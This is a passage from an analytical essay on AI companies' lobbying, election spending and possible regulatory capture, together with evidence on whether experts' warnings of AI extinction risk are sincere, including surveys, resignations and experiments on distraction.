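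*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents, because companies like Google and Facebook end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rather let judges apply long-standing fraud and negligence law. His warning may hold for technology law in general, but the revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws put most of the burden on incumbents. A start-up with 20 employees that builds a product on someone else's model has almost no obligations under either law.

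The table shows the positions of five companies and one investor, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded.

| Proposal | In favour | Against, or asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice | OpenAI and Google had earlier asked for lighter duties; Meta refused to sign the code |
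| California's SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European schemes to count instead; trade groups that include Google and Meta opposed it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the governor's amendments | Andreessen Horowitz |
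| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
| White House accord (2026, voluntary) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia | |

Andreessen Horowitz's and Meta's opposition to binding rules fits both theories. If strict rules favour the leading developers, then companies trailing them and investors in start-ups should oppose those rules, which would probably hurt them. OpenAI and Google are better tests, because they should benefit if alarm leads to regulatory capture.

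### Requests in public and in private

In May 2023, when no bill proposed licensing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable ones. A month later *Time* magazine published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022. In it, OpenAI resisted duties in the draft AI Act that were lighter than licensing, arguing that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. The final Act did not class them as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead.

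Google also urged European Union lawmakers to prioritize techniques that protect privacy, in a response to a consultation on the AI Act quoted in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025). Google added that these techniques would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to the data behind a model. That may be technically correct, but limiting regulators' access would also have spared Google an inspection.

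California's SB 1047 drew the widest opposition, although it applied to very few models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that large parts of the tech industry fought the bill "with all their might". OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate the risks it addressed.

Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill so that it would punish companies mainly after a disaster, based on the quality of their safety plans, instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. It also asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", as Yew and Judge note. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

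Anthropic asked California to abolish the closest thing to a licensing authority, so it probably did not want such an authority to keep out its competitors. But it did stand to gain from its amendments. It had published its own safety plan in 2023, and a law built around such plans would make its existing practice the legal standard. SB 53 similarly required little change from the leading developers, because most of them already published plans. Anthropic's support for that law is therefore weaker evidence of its willingness to accept burdensome rules than it might seem.

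### A national rule, or no rule

Companies that opposed state bills usually said they wanted one national law instead. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. The complaint is reasonable, since following fifty different reporting rules adds legal costs without making anybody safer.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a national standard in their place. This was an extreme form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Several AI companies lobbied for the ban as it stood, which suggests that they objected to more than the differences between state laws. Two months earlier, OpenAI had suggested that companies work with the government voluntarily in exchange for relief from state laws. Amodei called the ban too blunt and proposed a federal law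 requiring companies to publish safety plans, which could then replace the state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AI companies next reached an agreement with his government on 29 September 2026. In it, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

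Companies that had fought SB 1047's compulsory audits thus accepted audits they could later abandon, as the theory of reassurance predicts. A voluntary promise can calm voters and legislators, and it burdens a company about as much as a binding one while the company wants to keep it, but not at all once it doesn't. Anthropic signed too, but it later asked Congress to make audits compulsory.

### Lobbying in Washington

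Lobbying firms in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying that year, more than any other company in any industry. Much of Meta's spending concerned matters other than AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI were new to lobbying and had hardly spent time in Washington a few years earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The table gives federal lobbying spending in 2026 in millions of dollars. The figures for the first two quarters come from the campaign groups Tech Oversight and Issue One. Those for the third come from Infobae and, for Meta, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

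| Company | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The last three companies reported spending $5.79 million between them on lobbying in the third quarter. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put their total at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier by its count. Infobae attributes the difference between the two totals to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two companies use the one in the lobbying law. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links the increase in spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation.

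Companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on, but not what they ask for. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* lists some of those subjects. Anthropic's included the AI provisions of a child safety bill, export controls on chips, and a bill to make data centres pay for the electricity they use. OpenAI's included copyright, security tests for frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, which limit where it can sell its chips. OpenAI's filing confirms that it wanted the antitrust protection at issue in the pacing dispute, but doesn't show whether it wanted strict or weak safety oversight.

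These sums are tiny for companies worth a trillion dollars or more, but that does not mean that the companies care little about the outcome. Let C be what a rule would cost a company, L what it spends on lobbying, and p the amount by which lobbying reduces the chance that the rule passes. Lobbying is worthwhile if

p × C > L

At its 2026 rate, OpenAI spends about $5 million a year on lobbying. If a rule would cost it $500 million, a year of lobbying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the rule by more than one percentage point. The same calculation applies to a company that stands to gain $500 million from a rule that hurts its rivals, so we can't tell from the amount spent whether a company is trying to block a rule or get one passed.

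### Money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups behind it stated their goals. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. The first large one for AI, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Its network raised $125 million from donors including Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

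Leading the Future (2025) said in a press release that it would support candidates who favoured a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". Gold (2025) reported for CNN, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, that Meta had set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, started a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted more regulation. Scripps News reports that its main fundraising arm collected $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million would be about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

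The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025, when he was far behind the leaders in a crowded field. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped his campaign. But he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

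By the November general election, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its report, with two races still uncalled.

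Those counts overstate Leading the Future's success, because many of the candidates it funded were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

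In South Carolina, two committees aligned with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Democrats did well across the country that night, so her defeat is weak evidence of how AI money affected the race. Leading the Future's side also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Public First supported several Republicans who lost.

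A winning candidate may not do what a donor hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Two thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians who want to win again have to take that into account.

In the congressional races, the network that wanted stricter rules spent more than its rival. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about those races when he complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But donors connected with the industry could also spend elsewhere. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican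 campaigns.

Opponents of regulation can also achieve more with the same money. A federal law has to pass the House and the Senate and escape a presidential veto. Suppose a bill has an even chance at each stage, so that it becomes law one time in eight. Supporters who could guarantee the result at one stage would raise its chance to one in four, while opponents who could do the same would reduce it to zero. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made a similar point after the election when he said, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

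The election therefore fits both theories, for different companies. Anthropic paid for a campaign to regulate its own industry, which a company might do either to seek capture through alarm or because it meant its warnings. Some of the candidates it helped had written state laws that exempt small companies, so they were an odd choice for a company that mainly wanted to keep small companies out. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz paid for the opposing campaign. OpenAI was divided, and after Bores's defeat its employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

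### What researchers on capture have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, whereas critics who accuse AI companies of capture usually mean that the companies want strict rules. The experts cited attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computing power at which its stricter rules begin.

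Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, mostly with Americans in government, universities and think tanks, and excluded anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. In 15 interviews, experts chose agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider at all. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

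The numbers measure what these experts believed, not how often companies did each thing, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts also thought that American AI policy did not yet reflect capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those made by companies, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. The firm invests in start-ups, so it gains if legislators see every safety rule as a favour to OpenAI.

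News reports also show which arguments companies use. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring conferences and threatening to leave a country, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection they had compiled with other researchers, and 75 came from Reuters' coverage of AI regulation around three international summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

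The study found 249 instances. About half of the articles contained an argument that justified the companies' behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or would make the nation fall behind its rivals. None of these three arguments is that AI itself is dangerous. The companies in these reports were mostly trying to avoid rules, which supports the theory of reassurance.

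The total of 249 is less reliable than the order of the arguments. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had none in common, and they settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes breaking existing privacy or copyright law, which can be wrong without influencing any regulator. It also includes both exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its harms, so almost anything a company says about AI could count as capture. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

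Ten of the instances involved the "revolving door", in which people move between public office and the companies they oversaw. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral. Such a move gives a former official who already knows whom to contact in government a financial interest in lighter rules.

Yew and Judge examine the use of safety work itself to avoid regulation, which the other two projects touch on only briefly. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that software can reduce the law's burden on a company. A company can design a product so that a rule no longer applies to it, or influence how the next rule is written.

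Yew and Judge give the example of encrypted messaging. A company that can't read its users' messages protects their privacy, but it also has nothing to hand over when a government demands them. Yew and Judge also point to safety testing. If a company invents the tests, runs them on its own models and tells legislators that the science is too young for fixed standards, legislators may leave safety to the company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have called such testing "nascent".

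Talk of danger can reassure people when a company agrees that AI might be catastrophic and then presents its own tests as the answer. Yew and Judge's examples show that safety work can have this effect, but one would need to study a particular law to find out whether it did in that case. They don't claim that the tests fail or that companies devised them to reassure people. A science of testing can also really be immature, in which case fixed standards might force companies to pass bad tests.

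*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on AI sent to American federal agencies, to test the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can check. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Companies don't seem to dominate public comments by volume of evidence, but they may not need to if they can meet regulators privately.

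### A standard of proof

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. An industry's approval of a law is not enough to meet the test, because industries sometimes approve of good laws too.

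New York's RAISE Act is a useful case because it changed between June 2025, when the legislature passed it, and December, when Governor Hochul agreed to sign it. The public interest might be to make AI disasters less likely at a reasonable cost, but that is debatable. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, and although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, some also named innovation or competitiveness. Someone who gives those goals equal weight could consider a weaker law better.

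Hochul's amendments moved the law towards what the industry wanted. The legislature's version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths, and the amendments removed that ban. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Removing the ban matters more than cutting the fines, because even $30 million is only 0.06 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Not every change favoured the companies. The final law creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

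Investors and trade groups openly opposed the bill, but whether their opposition caused the changes is harder to establish. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores a few weeks before Hochul signed, but Bores had already voted and the decision was Hochul's. The campaign may have warned her what to expect, or she may have ignored it. She also had other reasons to amend the bill. Much of the new wording came from California's SB 53, which spared companies from following two sets of rules, and Trump had ordered his lawyers to challenge state AI laws only the week before. Proving that the industry caused the changes would take something like a company's draft that reappears in the amendments, or a series of meetings followed by the deletions the company had asked for.

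The RAISE Act meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, and it suggests the kind of capture that weakens a rule, which Carpenter calls "corrosive". The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the new office will enforce it.

The accusation that Anthropic has captured regulation through alarm fails because its warnings have not yet produced a federal law that could favour it, and the state laws it supported place their main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. It may still be attempting capture. If Congress gave a regulator the power to block new models, as Amodei has asked, one could test for capture by comparing how often the regulator delayed models from newcomers and from leading companies with equal results on the same safety tests.

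## Who gives the warnings, and what their motives prove

A company's lobbying doesn't show where its alarm came from. If executives made up the danger to sell AI or to keep out competitors, the alarm should be no older than their companies, and people with nothing to sell should be calmer. Two writers have used tests like these to defend the warnings. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in October 2026 that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". The journalist Garrison Lovely made a more cautious case in late 2024, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*.

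### Fears older than the companies

Alan Turing was working at the University of Manchester when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, and no AI industry existed to benefit from the prediction. Norbert Wiener, who published his warning in 1960, was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no AI company.

In a 1965 paper, the British statistician Irving John Good described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) traces one step of the modern argument for extinction risk to him. But Good's paper began by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon. He changed his mind only in old age, so he is a poor example of an early alarmist.

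David Krueger, an AI researcher who now heads the nonprofit Evitable, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that the idea that AI warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades. In the same testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Both statements can be true, since people can use a fear they did not invent, as Edison did with the fear of electric shock.

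The founders' early statements are more relevant to their motives. Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who were worried about superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

In a podcast interview in July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei worried that competing organisations would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI's executives build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley's proposal resembles the plan Amodei published in September 2026, so Amodei is unlikely to have thought of the plan merely to help Anthropic's share sale.

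Sam Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By June he was helping to found the company. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had echoed Musk's own fears to win him over. Musk now owns a competitor, so his allegation also deserves some suspicion. But a warning can be useful to someone starting a company as well as to someone who already has one.

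The early statements are good evidence that Amodei did not make up the danger after he had something to sell, but they don't show that he and Altman have spoken about it in the same way since. Obsolete documents how Altman's tone changed. In November 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct and that we were heading for "the best world ever". In September 2024 he published an essay that did not mention extinction and specified only one drawback of AI, its effect on jobs. A month later Amodei published 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly to shed his reputation as a doomer.

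Lovely attributes the softer tone to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he acknowledges that the two men may have changed their minds. In September 2026 both were warning about AI again, while their companies prepared to sell shares. If commercial interest explains both changes, it must have favoured calm in 2024 and alarm in 2026. That is possible, but because commercial interest could explain either tone, the tone alone is not enough evidence for it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a simpler explanation for the second change.

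### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked a much larger group than the founders. It collected answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 percent (2,052) answered, and AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

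The researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3 percent on average, with a median of 10 percent. A year earlier the mean was 16.2 percent and the median 5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A modest shift in opinion can double the median because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10.

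AI Impacts asked the question in three versions. In the combined answers, 51 percent of 1,489 researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave a chance of at least 25 percent.

Alexander uses the survey to argue that experts without ties to big companies are "just as concerned" as those who have them. He gives no figures by employer, and the survey is badly suited to the comparison. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few researchers at frontier developers, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it drew on. The survey supports a weaker claim, that concern is common among researchers who are mostly academics and don't profit from Anthropic's shares. These researchers also have reasons to reassure people, since their careers depend on AI.

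The low response rate matters more. About 760 researchers, only 4 percent of those AI Impacts invited, gave a chance of at least 10 percent. The 90 percent who didn't answer may think much the same, or they may have ignored the survey because the subject doesn't worry them. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as unworried ones, then 51 percent of respondents being worried would mean about 34 percent of everyone invited was, which is still a large minority.

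Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked whether some groups were more likely than others to answer the 2023 survey, and found that most responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the results are skewed by factors such as where researchers work or how senior they are. It can't rule out a difference in worry between people who answered and people who didn't, because nobody knows how worried the people who didn't answer were.

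The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about being able to automate every occupation, their answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled forecast. Their figures for extinction may be just as rough.

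Someone can also give extinction a 10 percent chance without thinking about it much. Forty-six percent of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with the wrong goals, compared with 83 percent for false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. The researchers also disagreed on what to do. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one and 34 percent a slower one.

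Other surveys are less useful for testing motives. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 10 percent if nobody adds more safeguards. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. People who choose to work on a risk are likely to think it is serious, and these experts needed experience or publications in fields such as AI governance and risk. Some had nominated themselves or been suggested by a colleague.

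In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

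### Famous experts and their funders

Individual estimates differ far more than the survey averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some of the best-known ones.

| Person | Position | Estimated chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | University professor | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of a nonprofit | Over 95% |
| Elon Musk | Owner of an AI company | 10–30% |
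| Dario Amodei | Head of an AI company | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | University professor | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly at Google | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly at Meta, now runs an AI company | Under 0.01% |

The two highest figures come from people who do not run AI companies, and the lowest comes from someone who does. If alarm were only a sales technique, we would expect something closer to the reverse. But these people are famous partly for their opinions, and some mean extinction by "doom" while others mean a permanent loss of control. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", though he thought a 10 percent chance within a decade was not unreasonable.

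Alexander relies heavily on Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is misleading in Hinton's case, because he worked at Google for ten years and left in May 2023. Swoboda and colleagues report that he resigned mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. His resignation suggests that he is sincere, but he formed his opinion while he worked at Google.

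Bengio stayed at his university, but he has indirect links to Anthropic's early investors. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. Its first funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested that year. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI Impacts, so one of Anthropic's early investors has helped pay for the research that Alexander cites as independent.

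The dates make it unlikely that this money bought anyone's opinion. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and Bengio began warning of extinction two years before he founded LawZero. It seems more likely that people who already shared a belief found one another. Still, donors decide which researchers can afford to work on a question full-time, so the public may hear more from worried researchers than it otherwise would.

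### People who left, and people who stayed

Someone who resigns over the danger of AI gives up more than someone who signs a letter about it. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares departing employees had already earned, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that at the time.

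Alex Turner, whose job at Google DeepMind was to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone, left in June 2026 and said in September that Coxon was right. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

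Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He said the companies understate the danger, because executives express fear in private but choose their words to sound sensible in public. The theory that the warnings are advertising implies the opposite. Lovely once asked an employee of a leading AI company about this and was told that the founders' concern was usually genuine. But both accounts rest on private conversations that nobody else can check.

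Resigning can bring rewards too, such as attention and a new career. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose work would matter much less if AI were safe. But staying usually pays better, so money is an unlikely motive for resigning.

Giving up money shows that people believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right, since people have sacrificed a great deal for false beliefs. The reported departures are also a biased sample. A researcher who leaves because she finds the talk of extinction absurd probably just takes another job, and newspapers don't report it.

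People who still work at AI companies have more to lose by speaking candidly than those who have left. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high," a phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger.

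Nanda's reason may be sincere, but it is also convenient, since it lets him keep his job. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. Safety teams are overrepresented, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

In 2026, a larger group of insiders signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which said the world had no tools for deliberately slowing AI development and asked the US government for help. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* counts more than 1,250 signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Many of them earn their living from AI, so they have commercial reasons both to want a slowdown and to oppose one. It could protect the lead of a company whose shares they own, or make those shares worth less.

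### Executives who see no danger

Lovely proposed another test: if fear of extinction served the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should be spreading it. When he wrote in late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. He found that Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who had said explicitly that AI could end humanity.

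Other technology executives mostly dismissed fears about advanced AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. Satya Nadella said the same year that he was not at all worried about AI reaching human level. There were exceptions within the same companies, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the statement on extinction in 2023.

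These examples count against an industry-wide conspiracy, but they don't rule out self-interest among the frontier developers. A slowdown would cost Nvidia sales whichever developer was ahead. Meta was giving away its models in 2024, so rules against open weights would have hurt it. OpenAI kept its weights private and sold access to its models, so it might have gained from the same rules. A commenter on Obsolete similarly suggested that executives take different positions on extinction because their companies have different market strategies.

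So Huang's calm fits his interests about as well as Amodei's alarm is supposed to fit Amodei's. According to a book that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. That motive doesn't show that he was wrong about the technology of 2014.

### Testing the claim of distraction

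Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. That could be true even if the warnings are sincere. In a June 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps. The first is the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies focus the debate on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

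They doubt the first effect, for example. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if fear did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. They also point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives.

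One of these writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk and so has an interest in rejecting the argument. That interest doesn't matter here, because he and his colleagues have set out their reasoning rather than asking readers to trust them. A reader who thinks extinction talk did attract investment can look for evidence of it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that found no such distraction among the general public. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people online. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

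In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

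The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the extra fear displaced present concerns, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
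|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi wrote down 69 hypotheses before they collected the data. With that many tests, some will look significant by luck, so the table shows whether each result is significant after a correction for this. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, and its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment had more participants and showed no fall.

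The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, although five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee has to choose which dangers to address. Anyone who says that extinction talk has distracted governments would have to show which other issues politicians dropped.

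### Two warnings that outsiders could check

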